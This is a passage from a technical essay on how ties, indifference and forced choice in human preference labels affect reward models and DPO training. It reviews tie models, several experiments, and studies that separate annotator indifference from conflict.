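The bias grows with θ. With θ = 2, forced choice shrinks very small differences by 11% and a difference of 3 by 7%, which is close to a uniform change of scale. With θ = 5, it shrinks very small differences by 44% and a difference of 3 by 28%. Liu, Ge and Zhu point out that, by Wang and colleagues' estimates, 83.6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF have a preference strength between −0.6 and 2.94, a range where the bias can be large relative to Δ.

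The bias never reverses the order of two responses, because Δ̂ rises whenever Δ does. But it can make comparisons inconsistent. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, B is 1 point better than C, and θ = 5. The formula gives a biased difference of 0.58 for each pair, so A and C should differ by 1.17, but the formula gives 1.30 for that comparison. No set of scores fits all three differences, so a Bradley–Terry model can only approximate them.

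The bias would also vary between prompts if annotators found differences harder to see on some of them. A true difference of 1 would be estimated as 0.90 where θ = 2 and as 0.58 where θ = 5. A reward model trained on both kinds of prompt would underestimate differences in quality most where annotators were least sure.

### Do annotators guess evenly?

The formula assumes that an annotator who would declare a tie picks each response half the time when forced to choose. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't require this. Without a tie option, the annotator could pick whichever response seems better, however small the perceived difference. The better response would then win with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and forced choice would cause no bias.

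In would-be ties, annotators who follow the perceived difference are hard to distinguish from those who flip a coin. With θ = 2 and Δ = 1, the first group picks the better response 58% of the time and the second 50%. Detecting the gap between these rates would take about 330 would-be ties from pairs with these values, at 80% power and a 5% significance level.

The line experiment supports the assumption only for close pairs. The picks that ties replaced were mostly guesses when the lines were close, but contained some real information when the lines were further apart. Forced choice may therefore cause little bias when annotators declare ties despite a visible difference.

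Guesses can also favour a feature unrelated to quality, such as length, and then they don't cancel out as random guesses would. Suppose two responses are equally good, θ = 2, and annotators who see no difference pick the longer response 70% of the time. The longer response then wins 57% of all judgements, and a reward model learns to score it 0.27 higher than the other. If this happens in many pairs, the model learns to reward length.

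### How a tie enters the loss

Half-labels need only a small change to the usual loss. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each judgement a value Z between 0 and 1 and minimise

loss = −Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ).

Z is 1 if the first response wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if the two tie. The same formula can handle finer answers, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". One suggestion is to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, so that the number has an agreed meaning.

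Their mathematical case for half-labels assumes what they call the "wisdom of the crowd", meaning that the average label for any pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. For example, if 80% of people prefer it, annotators could record a win 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, finer labels have the same expected loss as forced choices but vary less, and the paper proves that this makes a model less prone to fitting noise. The assumption also rules out the shrinkage in the worked example above, where the average label is 0.71 but the Bradley–Terry probability for a difference of 1 is 0.73.

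Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, instead build Rao and Kupper's model into direct preference optimisation. Their method uses one loss for pairs with a winner and another for ties:

win loss = −log σ(Δ − α)

tie loss = −log [(e^(2α) − 1) / ((1 + e^(Δ + α))(1 + e^(−Δ + α)))]

Here α is the indifference threshold, ln θ, and Δ is the difference in implicit reward between the responses. The win loss pushes the chosen response's implicit reward above the other's by more than α. With α = 0.5, the gradient of this loss with respect to Δ has magnitude 0.62 at the start of training, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. The tie loss is lowest at Δ = 0, so it pulls the two rewards back together when they differ.

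In this model, a tie's probability is a constant times P(1 beats 2) × P(2 beats 1), so a tie adds the same loss as one win for each response, apart from a constant. Davidson's model uses the square root of that product, so a tie counts as half a win for each. Guo and colleagues note that Davidson's model would also work with DPO, since it depends only on Δ, but they did not test it. The table shows how strongly each kind of tie pulls Δ towards zero.

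| Current Δ | Half-label | Rao–Kupper tie (θ = 2) | Davidson tie (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

In DPO, every pair starts with a score difference of Δ = 0. A tie therefore has no effect on the language model until other pairs have changed it, whereas a forced winner pushes the scores apart from the start.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object that Rao and Kupper's model adds a parameter to tune and would need several more for a five-point scale. They also argue that a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences, not predict ties. Statisticians routinely estimate thresholds from data, as Agresti did for the seven-point scale in the typewriter ribbon experiment, so trial and error is not the only way to set them. But half-labels are simpler, and they have a clear advantage when nobody knows which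 tie model describes the annotators.

### Experiments with ties from language models

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no dataset with ties declared by people. They first ran a simulation with a known reward function, in which a program generated ties and assigned them random winners. A reward model trained with ties recovered the true differences slightly better than one trained on forced winners. Its average error was lower by 0.021 at θ = 2 and by 0.035 at θ = 10, which fits the prediction that the bias grows with θ.

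They then tried to correct the bias in HH-RLHF, which contains no ties. At each training step, their method treats the model's current difference as the biased Δ̂, solves the formula for Δ, and puts the corrected value into the usual loss. The correction appears to go in the wrong direction. The loss is lowest when the value put into it matches the observed win rate, so in the worked example the corrected value would settle at 0.90 and the model's own difference at 0.80. To recover 1, the method would have to shrink the model's difference before comparing it with the labels.

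The method nevertheless raised accuracy on held-out pairs. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, picked the recorded winner 53.3% of the time after ordinary DPO and 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. Removing the bias probably doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, and the bias doesn't change that order. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, two language-model judges preferred the corrected version's answers to ordinary DPO's in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner.

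In their last experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu used the language models Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b to label whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%). Both shares are far smaller than those in Chatbot Arena, and Qwen's is about four times Llama's even though both models were given the same question. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures with different proportions of ties, using either ordinary DPO or a version with Rao and Kupper's loss. The tie-aware version did better as the proportion rose, and its advantage was clearest when every pair was a tie.

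That last comparison provides little evidence about learning from ties. When every pair is a tie and every Δ starts at zero, the tie loss has zero gradient, so the tie-aware model should not change. Ordinary DPO trains on the recorded winners of pairs that a language model rated equal. The result suggests that learning from arbitrary winners can be worse than not training at all.

Guo and colleagues used more ties. They drew training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 scores four responses to each prompt, and counted a pair as a tie if both responses had the same score. By this definition, 17.0% of UltraFeedback's pairs are ties. In one of them, two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset lists one as the winner.

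The paper that introduced TODO fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B with that method and with ordinary DPO, varying the proportion of ties in the training data from 0% to 30%. It then tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Ties in training | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: TODO | Llama 3: DPO | Llama 3: TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
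| 10% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| 20% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| 30% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TODO beat DPO in every row, including the one without ties. In that row, the methods differ only in the threshold α that TODO subtracts from Δ, so information from ties cannot explain the lead. For Mistral, nearly all of that lead comes from one of the benchmark's five categories, a set of older preference data on which accuracy was 49.2% with DPO and 61.1% with TODO. Adding ties raised TODO's average by at most 0.8 points.

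The results for written answers are also mixed. On MT Bench, where a GPT-4 model graded replies to open-ended questions, Mistral's score under TODO fell steadily from 6.74 with no ties to 6.24 with 30% ties. Llama 3 scored best with 20% ties, at 6.91, up from 6.74 with none. Every training set was the same size, so each added tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. A developer who would otherwise discard ties can add them without giving up any of those pairs.

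### Ties declared by people

Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used one set of 20,000 votes with no ties and another of 20,000 votes of which 17% were ties, then tested each version of the model on 1,500 other votes. With ties in the training data, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3% for DPO and rose from 76.8% to 78.5% for TODO.

This is the best evidence so far that human ties can improve training, but the effect is small and sensitive to the threshold. The figures for TODO match those the paper gives for α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, which the paper names as its setting, accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 77.9%. With 1,500 test votes, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Training also failed at some larger thresholds, on UltraFeedback without ties at α = 0.8 and on three of the four datasets at α = 1.2.

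*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a much higher threshold for a reward model that scores AI-generated videos. It set θ to 5, equivalent to α = 1.61, which implies that two equally good videos tie 67% of the time. A suitable threshold depends on the scale of the scores, so a value that fails in DPO may work for a separate reward model.

The researchers partly chose the threshold for a tie in this dataset. Five professional annotators rated videos from 1 to 3 for motion, visual quality and how well they matched the request. A program then added up the ratings, giving visual quality half the weight of the other two, and recorded a tie if two videos' totals differed by no more than 1. If the weights were 1 for visual quality and 2 for each of the others, a one-step advantage in visual quality alone would count as a tie even if all five annotators had noticed it.

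The resulting model chose the better video in 86.6% of clear pairs on VideoGen-RewardBench, compared with 73.6% for VideoAlign, the strongest earlier model in the comparison. When the test included ties, the figures were 72.2% and 61.3%. This improvement is large, but it can't be attributed to the tie loss, because Cheng and colleagues also changed the architecture and training data, and they took the tie loss from the paper that introduced VideoAlign. They reported no version trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for comparison. The training formula in the main text has no term for ties, although the appendix gives one.

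*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) makes the strongest claim for ties. It argues that many pairs in standard benchmarks differ by less than a labeller can reliably detect, and that forcing a choice on them adds harmful noise. It reports that small language models allowed to declare ties can provide better training data than large language models or human experts who must pick a winner. If this holds up, developers could save money by using cheaper labellers with a tie option. However, the finding concerns tie-aware training as a whole and does not imply that the small models judge better than the experts, who might provide even better data if they could also declare ties.

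The paper also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". Rao and Kupper's loss depends only on Δ, so it cannot use this distinction. Teaching a language model to avoid two equally bad responses requires an objective that also depends on how good each response is.

### Simulated ties and half-labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested half-labels with simulated annotators. They took about 77,000 pairs from a public dataset and used a large reward model to estimate, for each pair, the share of people who would prefer the first response. From these shares they generated labels with two, three or five levels. They then trained two small reward models on each set of labels and on the shares themselves, and tested them on RewardBench.

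| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding ties improves both models by over three points, but the simulation makes ties unusually helpful. Suppose 65% of people would prefer the first response. In the forced-choice data, the program records the second response as the winner 35% of the time. In the three-level data, it records a tie 70% of the time and a win for the first response otherwise, so the second response never wins. Real annotators with a tie option still pick the wrong response sometimes, as they did in the line experiment, so their ties would probably help less than the simulated ones, which replace every wrong answer.

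In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little between 0% and 75% ties, ranging from 75.5% to 77.5% for the Llama model and from 82.4% to 84.9% for Gemma. With only ties, accuracy fell to 44% for Llama and 49% for Gemma, because a model can fit every label by giving all responses the same score.

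Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the reward differences. The researchers measured how well each model's probabilities matched the simulated population shares, using a loss where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.69. Gemma scored 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. A model that never sees a tie can therefore rank responses correctly and still be far too confident. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to pick the better of two answers, but it could matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the language model responds to the size of the reward.

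Guo and colleagues did not test half-labels, and Liu, Pan and colleagues did not test Rao and Kupper's loss, so their results cannot show which works better. A useful comparison would apply both methods to the same human judgements and include versions that drop the ties or in which the same annotators have to pick a winner.

### Testing a reward model on ties

A benchmark with only clear pairs cannot detect whether a model scores equally good responses differently. RewardBench counts a model as correct whenever it scores the better response higher, whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. Its successor, RewardBench 2 (2025), has a subset called Ties.

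A test that includes ties needs a rule for when a reward model predicts one, since two scores are almost never exactly equal. One option is to predict the most probable outcome under the tie model. With θ = 5, a tie is the most probable outcome whenever the scores differ by less than 1.53. TODO uses an α of 0.5, which makes θ 1.65, so a tie is never the most probable outcome, even for identical responses. Low accuracy on tied pairs could therefore reflect the rule rather than the reward model.

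Questions with several correct answers avoid this problem. If a user asks for a prime number below 20, then 7 and 13 are equally correct and 9 is wrong. A good reward model should score the correct answers close together and well above the wrong one. The tester can compare the spread among the correct answers with the gap to the wrong answer, without choosing a threshold or knowing the scale of the scores. Answers to such questions are easy to check, but the questions don't test ties between long responses with different strengths.

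### When to drop near-ties

Some developers keep only the pairs with the clearest winners. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, when Meta built Llama 3, it asked annotators to rate the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, then trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better".

Dropping pairs with the weakest preferences is reasonable when annotators had to choose and those choices are close to guesses. If the reward model's agreement rates on the *Llama 2* helpfulness data reflect how reliable the labels are, one "significantly better" label carries about 45 times as much information about which response is better as one "negligibly better/unsure" label. A developer with plenty of clear pairs loses little by dropping the others, and avoids training on arbitrary winners.

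The case for dropping ties is weaker when annotators have explicitly declared them. A tie between a long response and a short one is evidence that the extra length didn't matter. If the developer drops such ties, and the better response in the remaining pairs tends to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. Training on ties can help prevent this because it penalises the model for giving different scores to responses that annotators judged equal.

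Pairs with very large differences can also encourage shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues found that when their training data included pairs of real and artificial videos, the reward model could tell them apart by superficial flaws and became less sensitive to finer differences between similar videos. They capped the score gap for these easy pairs at the average gap among harder pairs. Accuracy was 72.2% with the cap and 62.2% without it. Clear winners are therefore useful only if they are better for the reasons the reward model is supposed to learn.

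The effect also depends on whether a developer drops close pairs or individual judgements. If the developer has independent evidence that two responses are nearly equal and removes every judgement of that pair, the win rates of all the other pairs stay the same. But if the developer removes only the judgements in which an annotator declared a tie or marked a weak preference, the remaining judgements exaggerate the difference between the two responses, as in the estimate of 1.31 for a true value of 1. Under Rao and Kupper's model, a stricter cut-off exaggerates it further, up to a limit of twice the true difference.

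## Indifference, conflict, absent preference and divided opinion

The usual methods of training on ties treat a declared tie as evidence that two responses deserve similar scores, and a Bradley–Terry model treats an even split the same way. This is reasonable if annotators were indifferent, but they may also split evenly because they are torn, have no view, or disagree with one another.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on the first chapter of a novel. Answer K is kinder, with praise for the dialogue and a gentle suggestion to cut a few pages. Answer C is more candid, with a warning that most readers would give up by page three. Out of 100 judgements, 50 favour each answer. Four different states could lie behind that result:

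- **Indifference:** the annotators have compared the answers and would be equally happy with either.
- **Conflict:** they see strong reasons for each answer and cannot rank them.
- **Absent preference:** they have formed no view, perhaps because they never read fiction. If they pick an answer anyway, the pick is a non-attitude.
- **Divided opinion:** half of them firmly prefer K and the other half firmly prefer C.

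Conflict is close to what philosophers call incomparability. *Incommensurable Values* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two options as incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other, and gives the example of studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher. People can sometimes still choose between values that share no common measure. James Griffin described "trumping", in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another, so an annotator for whom candour trumps kindness will always pick C.

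### Improving one answer slightly

If K+ is K with a clumsy sentence fixed, an annotator who was indifferent between K and C should prefer K+ to C, because K+ is better than K and K was exactly as good as C. A conflicted annotator can agree that K+ is better than K and still be unable to choose between K+ and C, because the choice was hard for reasons other than the clumsy sentence. This is the small-improvement argument, which some philosophers consider the strongest argument that options can be incomparable.

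The test must also compare K+ with K. An annotator with no view of the answers may not prefer K+ even to K, and one who fails to notice the change won't either. The improvement also has to be large enough to measure. If it adds only 0.2 to K's score, an indifferent annotator will pick K+ over C about 55% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% takes hundreds of repeats.

Luce's threshold can produce the same pattern without any conflict. Suppose an annotator's scores are 0 for K, 0.6 for C and 1.2 for K+, and the annotator reports a preference only when two scores differ by more than 1. K ties with C, and C ties with K+, because both gaps are 0.6. But the annotator prefers K+ to K, because that gap is 1.2. This annotator judges everything on a single scale and misses small differences on it.

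A second improvement can help separate the two explanations. If the annotator prefers K++ to K+ and K+ to K, under a fixed threshold K++ must be more than two thresholds above K. C is at most one threshold above K, so the annotator must prefer K++ to C. An annotator who still can't choose between K++ and C is not applying one fixed threshold.

A defender of thresholds could reply that two drafts of the same answer are easier to compare than two different answers. If the threshold is 0.1 between drafts and 2 between K and C, and K and C start with equal scores, one of them could receive almost 20 barely visible improvements and the annotator would still report a tie. A threshold that can vary this much between pairs can explain almost any result, so the annotator's own account of why the choice was hard becomes important evidence.

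Espinoza (2008) objects in *The Small Improvement Argument* that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may be vague, as "tall" is, so that there is no definite answer to whether K+ is better than C. Other philosophers dispute this objection, but the distinction makes little difference to someone collecting labels, because in both cases the annotator has no ranking to report.

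### Divided opinion among annotators

In pooled data, a small improvement to one response can't distinguish divided opinion from conflict. If fifty annotators firmly prefer K and fifty firmly prefer C, fixing one sentence changes nobody's mind, so the split stays at 50–50. It would also stay at 50–50 if all hundred annotators were conflicted.

Asking the same people again is more useful. For example, suppose each annotator in two groups of 100 judges the pair once. In the first group, fifty people always choose K and fifty always choose C. In the second, everyone flips a coin. Each group produces about fifty wins for each answer, so a Bradley–Terry model learns a reward difference of about 0 from either. When the researcher asks everyone again, self-consistency is 100% in the first group and about 50% in the second.

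This check needs less data than measuring one person's choice frequency. If ten people each answered the same question twice by flipping a coin, the chance that all ten would repeat their first answers is 1 in 1,024. So if all ten do repeat them, it is very unlikely that the whole group was choosing at random.

Intermediate repeat rates, such as the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, are ambiguous. A rate of 75% could mean that half of the annotators have firm views and the rest choose at random, or that every annotator has a mild preference and follows it about 85% of the time.

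A chatbot that always gives the kinder answer disappoints nobody if its users are all indifferent, but it gives half of them the answer they like less if their opinion is evenly divided.

### Who should receive the kidney?

Much of the evidence that people can be torn comes from decisions with higher stakes than judging a chatbot's tone. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. In the first study, 60 people had to pick a patient on each of 15 questions, while 62 others could also answer "flip a coin".

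The group that had to choose cast 751 votes for the more popular patients and 149 for the less popular ones (83% to 17%). The other group cast 581 and 74 votes, and asked for a coin flip 275 times. The more popular patients get 89% if the coin flips are discarded, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither matches the 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of treating indecision as a mere tie. To match the group that had to choose, about 195 of the 275 coin flips (71%) would need to become votes for the more popular patients.

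People who ask for a coin flip often lean one way, but this doesn't show that they are in conflict. Rao and Kupper's threshold model gives similar totals if we treat all 15 questions as one pair and assume that people without a coin pick whichever patient seems even slightly better. The votes of the group that had to choose imply a difference of 1.62. With θ = 2.85, the model predicts 594 votes for the more popular patients, 61 for the others and 275 coin flips, close to the actual 581, 74 and 275.

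The second study compared explanations of indecision directly. Each participant judged 40 pairs of patients, and 106 of the 132 in the group with a coin option used it at least once. For each of the 106, McElfresh and colleagues fitted five models, in which a person tends to ask for a coin when:

- the patients' scores are close
- the scores are far apart
- both scores are low
- both scores are high
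- neither patient is better on every feature.

Every model gives each of the three possible answers a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. In the close-scores model, the scores are Δ for the first patient, −Δ for the second and a constant λ for the coin. This is Davidson's tie model with ν = e^λ and a doubled reward scale.

The model based on close scores fitted 29 people best, more than any other model that explains indecision. The model based on two high scores fitted 22 people best, the one based on scores far apart 11, and the one based on two low scores 8. The fifth model, which represents conflict, fitted nobody best. A neural network that doesn't explain indecision fitted 30 people best, and simpler baselines fitted the other six best.

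The conflict model's failure is weak evidence against conflict because the model judges each patient by the feature on which they compare worst. Under this rule, choosing between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old becomes hard if the younger patient has one extra drink a week. The rankings for individuals are also uncertain because the researchers fitted each model to only 20 of a person's answers. Still, the results support their conclusion that small differences explain some people's indecision but not everyone's. Some participants may also have asked for a coin because they didn't want to "play God", regardless of what they thought of the patients.

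### Indifference and indecision with gift cards

In the kidney studies, a person who considered the patients equal and a person who was torn had to give the same answer. *Model-Rich Approaches to Eliciting Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gave people separate ways to express indifference and indecision. Economists call a preference "weak" if it allows ties, and "incomplete" if the person can't compare some options.

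The experiment used six bundles of gift cards worth £20 each. Subjects at the University of St Andrews saw 50 menus of two to four bundles and could select as many as they liked from each. In one treatment, they could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu at random and each subject received a bundle from it, along with up to £2.40 in cash.

The payments gave indifferent and undecided subjects a reason to answer differently. Subjects who had selected every bundle on the menu received one at random and kept the full £2.40, which suits someone who doesn't mind which they get. Subjects who had postponed the choice paid 30p and chose at the end, which suits someone who is undecided but doesn't want to leave the result to chance. Picking a bundle they had earlier rejected cost subjects £1.20.

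When offered two bundles, subjects who could postpone the choice selected one bundle 74.5% of the time, selected both 13.5% and postponed 12.0%. Subjects who could not postpone selected one bundle 83.8% of the time and both 16.2%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, removing the option to postpone turned about three-quarters of the postponed choices into selections of one bundle, even though subjects could still select both.

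Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's 50 answers. In the model that makes most use of postponement, a person selects a bundle only if it is at least as good as every other bundle on the menu, and postpones if none is. Two bundles are tied if the person always selects or rejects them together. A person who never selects either bundle when both are available is undecided between them.

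A second model covers people who never postpone choosing. They select every bundle that nothing else on the menu beats, and they reveal indecision when they choose X and reject Y on one menu but choose Y on another that also offers X. This test is less conclusive, because the same answers also fit a person who is undecided between all the bundles that seemed tied.

Of the 273 subjects in the analysis, 154 came within ten answers of fitting one of the models. Ordinary complete preferences fitted 97 of them best, and incomplete preferences fitted the other 57. Among those 57 subjects, 36 were indifferent between the options in some pairs and could not compare the options in others.

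The count of 57 may be too high, because the models of incomplete preferences have many more chances to fit. Six bundles allow 209,527 incomplete rankings, compared with 4,683 complete rankings with ties. The model of complete preferences also counts every postponed choice as an error, including any that came from boredom. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because in 100,000 simulations of people choosing at random, none came closer than 18 answers to fitting any of the models.

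Subjects who could postpone choosing were also more consistent. Excluding the menus they postponed, about 13% of them made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 4% of those who had to choose. Some apparently irrational data may therefore come from forcing people to choose between options they can't compare.

### A model with competing priorities

A participant in an interview study about kidney allocation said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, take this as a sign of conflict. They searched 20 transcripts from that study for signs of indecision, and 18 contained at least one. But the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in unrehearsed speech, so the figure probably overstates how many participants were conflicted.

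Their model gives a person several priorities, such as kindness and candour, with weights that add up to 1. For each pair, it adds up the weighted reasons for the first option (s⁺) and for the second (s⁻) separately. Two quantities then determine the person's state:

r = s⁺ + s⁻ (how much is at stake)

κ = s⁺ − s⁻ (how far the reasons favour one side)

The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold τ_r. If r is at or above that threshold, the person is in conflict when the size of κ is less than τ_κ × r, and has a preference otherwise. The Bradley–Terry model uses only κ, so it cannot distinguish weak reasons that balance from strong ones that do.

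Suppose an annotator gives kindness and candour a weight of 0.5 each, and both thresholds are 0.25. K is kinder than C by 0.6, and C is more candid than K by 0.6. Then s⁺ and s⁻ are both 0.3, r is 0.6 and κ is 0, so the annotator is in conflict. If each gap were 0.15, r would be 0.15 and the annotator would be indifferent.

If K is made kinder by another 0.3, r rises to 0.30 and κ to 0.15 in the indifferent case, and the annotator prefers K. In the conflicted case, κ is also 0.15, but the annotator is still torn because r is 0.75 and κ would have to reach 0.19 to produce a preference.

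Making K more candid by 0.3 does resolve the conflict. κ is again 0.15, but r falls to 0.45, and the κ required is only 0.11. In this model, fixing what an annotator dislikes about an answer does more to resolve conflict than adding more of what they already like.

The model doesn't distinguish indifference from absent preference. If none of a person's priorities bears on a pair, r is 0 and the model labels the person indifferent, just as it would if they had weighed the options and found little difference between them.

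Flanigan and Si also describe people whose preferences concern a whole set of decisions. Someone who wants two goods shared equally between two people has no preference about who gets either good, considered alone, but would object if one person received both. Similarly, a user may not mind whether the doctor in one story is a man or a woman, yet dislike a chatbot that always makes doctors men. Comparisons of single stories would show a tie, and a chatbot trained on that tie could write about male doctors every time.

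### What forced choices cost in simulations

To estimate the harm done by forcing an answer, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with different weights on five features. A learning algorithm presented them with candidates two at a time, estimated their weights from the answers, and used the estimates to pick the best of five. The algorithm assumed that all answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people followed it when they had a clear preference, but used another rule when they were indifferent or conflicted.

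| Rule for forced answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate more like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the value lost through the learner's choices, relative to the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the value lost through its worst possible mistake, relative to the largest possible gap. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, but the learner usually picked a good candidate. Forced choice is therefore a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know what people value, or who needs to avoid rare but serious mistakes, than for one who only wants good choices on average.

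With both thresholds at 0.4, letting people report indecision saved at least 75 comparisons per person over ideal forced choices, in which everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model. A learner that used these reports brought the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, below 0.05 after about 25 comparisons. With ideal forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 comparisons. It was 0.34 when the learner discarded the indecisive answers.

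A report of conflict is informative because it gives both a lower and an upper bound on the weights. In the example of K and C, let w be the weight on kindness and 1 − w the weight on candour. If answers contain no noise, a forced pick of K shows only that w is above 0.5, which leaves half of the possible range. A report of conflict with τ_κ = 0.25 shows that w is between 0.375 and 0.625, which leaves a quarter.

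Merging indifference and conflict into a single "can't decide" answer barely affected the speed of learning, and the learner didn't need to know the thresholds in advance. But at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most pairs, ideal forced choices worked better than reports of indecision.

These savings may not carry over to chatbot data. The simulated people reported their states accurately apart from some noise, whereas real annotators may claim indecision to avoid effort. The learner was also given the five features that mattered, and it chose informative questions adaptively. Developers who collect comparisons of free text usually have no such list, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the benefit may be smaller when questions are not chosen adaptively.

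### What a learner should do in each case

If annotators are indifferent between two answers, the reward model should give both answers nearly equal scores. The developer can then choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or length.

Equal scores represent conflict poorly. A reward model that scores K and C equally, and K+ slightly above K, must also score K+ above C. Reinforcement learning will then favour K+ over C, although the annotator never expressed that preference. It is better to find out what would settle the conflict. If the novelist asked for blunt criticism, the annotator may easily choose C. The developer can also train the chatbot to ask what kind of feedback the novelist wants, or look for an answer that is both kind and candid. Gerasimou similarly advises that policymakers can act at once if people are indifferent, but may do better to wait and provide information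 if people are undecided.

A single reward score cannot represent conflict. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that reward functions assume complete preferences, and they list scores with several components as one alternative. Suppose answer K scores 5 for kindness and 2 for candour, while answer C scores 2 and 5. If one answer beats another only when it is at least as good on both counts and better on one, neither K nor C wins. Raising K's kindness score to 5.1 makes it better than the old K but still doesn't rank it against C, as in the small-improvement test. However, standard reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise, so somebody still has to decide how much kindness is worth how much candour.

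When an annotator has no preference, the developer should leave the label out or send the pair to someone who can judge it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, left incomparable clips out of their database. If an annotator who can't read code is asked to compare two computer programs, recording a tie would teach the reward model that the programs are equally good.

When opinion is divided, the developer has to decide how to treat people who disagree, and a better estimate of one score won't settle that. The developer could let users choose a style, train separate reward models for different groups, or pick one answer and accept that some users will dislike it. Flanigan and Si likewise distinguish conflict within one person, where the learner has to find out how that person wants to reconcile competing priorities, from conflict between people, where someone has to find a fair rule for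 trading one person's priorities against another's.

Common label formats don't record enough to tell these cases apart. HH-RLHF doesn't show whether the same person would choose the same way again, and the "negligibly better/unsure" label in *Llama 2* covers both indifference and doubt. Chatbot Arena has no separate option for a visitor who is torn between two good answers.

Two additions would fill most of the gap. Annotators who declare a tie could say whether either answer would do, each is better in an important way, or they can't judge. Developers could also show some pairs to several people twice and store an anonymous annotator identifier with each judgment, which would separate firm disagreement from individual indecision. Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that one "can't decide" button may be enough to estimate how much people value known features. But a developer couldn't use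 that button alone to decide whether to pick the cheaper answer or ask the user what kind of comments they want.

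## How inconsistent annotators move the indifference point

One annotator's labels can be inconsistent because of indifference or errors. Random errors affect both responses equally, so they weaken the preferences learned in training but don't move the indifference point. Directional errors favour one response, such as the one on the left, so they do move it.

### Errors that fall on both sides

Suppose a share ε of an annotator's answers are slips that record the opposite of what they meant. If the annotator would otherwise choose the first response with frequency p, the dataset shows a win for it when they mean to pick it and don't slip, or when they mean to pick the other and do:

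observed frequency = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

When p is 50%, the observed frequency is also 50%, whatever ε is. At any other p, slips move the observed frequency towards 50%. The table shows the effect when one answer in five is a slip (ε = 0.2).

| True choice frequency | True Δ | Observed frequency | Δ learned by a Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
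| 73% | 1.00 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

More data does not correct this. A million judgements would give a precise estimate that the annotator picks the better response 74% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.

Slips also make more pairs look tied. A researcher who counts observed frequencies between 45% and 55% as ties includes every pair with a true frequency between about 42% and 58%. If reward differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, the share of pairs that count as ties rises from 8% to 13%. Slips also make weak preferences harder to detect. Distinguishing a true 60% preference from 50% takes about 540 repeats, rather than 190.

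Random slips can still move a group's 50% point if some people slip more than others. Suppose half the annotators firmly prefer the kind answer K and slip 5% of the time, while the other half firmly prefer the candid answer C and slip 20% of the time. The first half pick K in 95% of their judgements and the second half in 20%, so K wins 57.5% of all judgements even though opinion is evenly divided.

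### How often annotators repeat themselves

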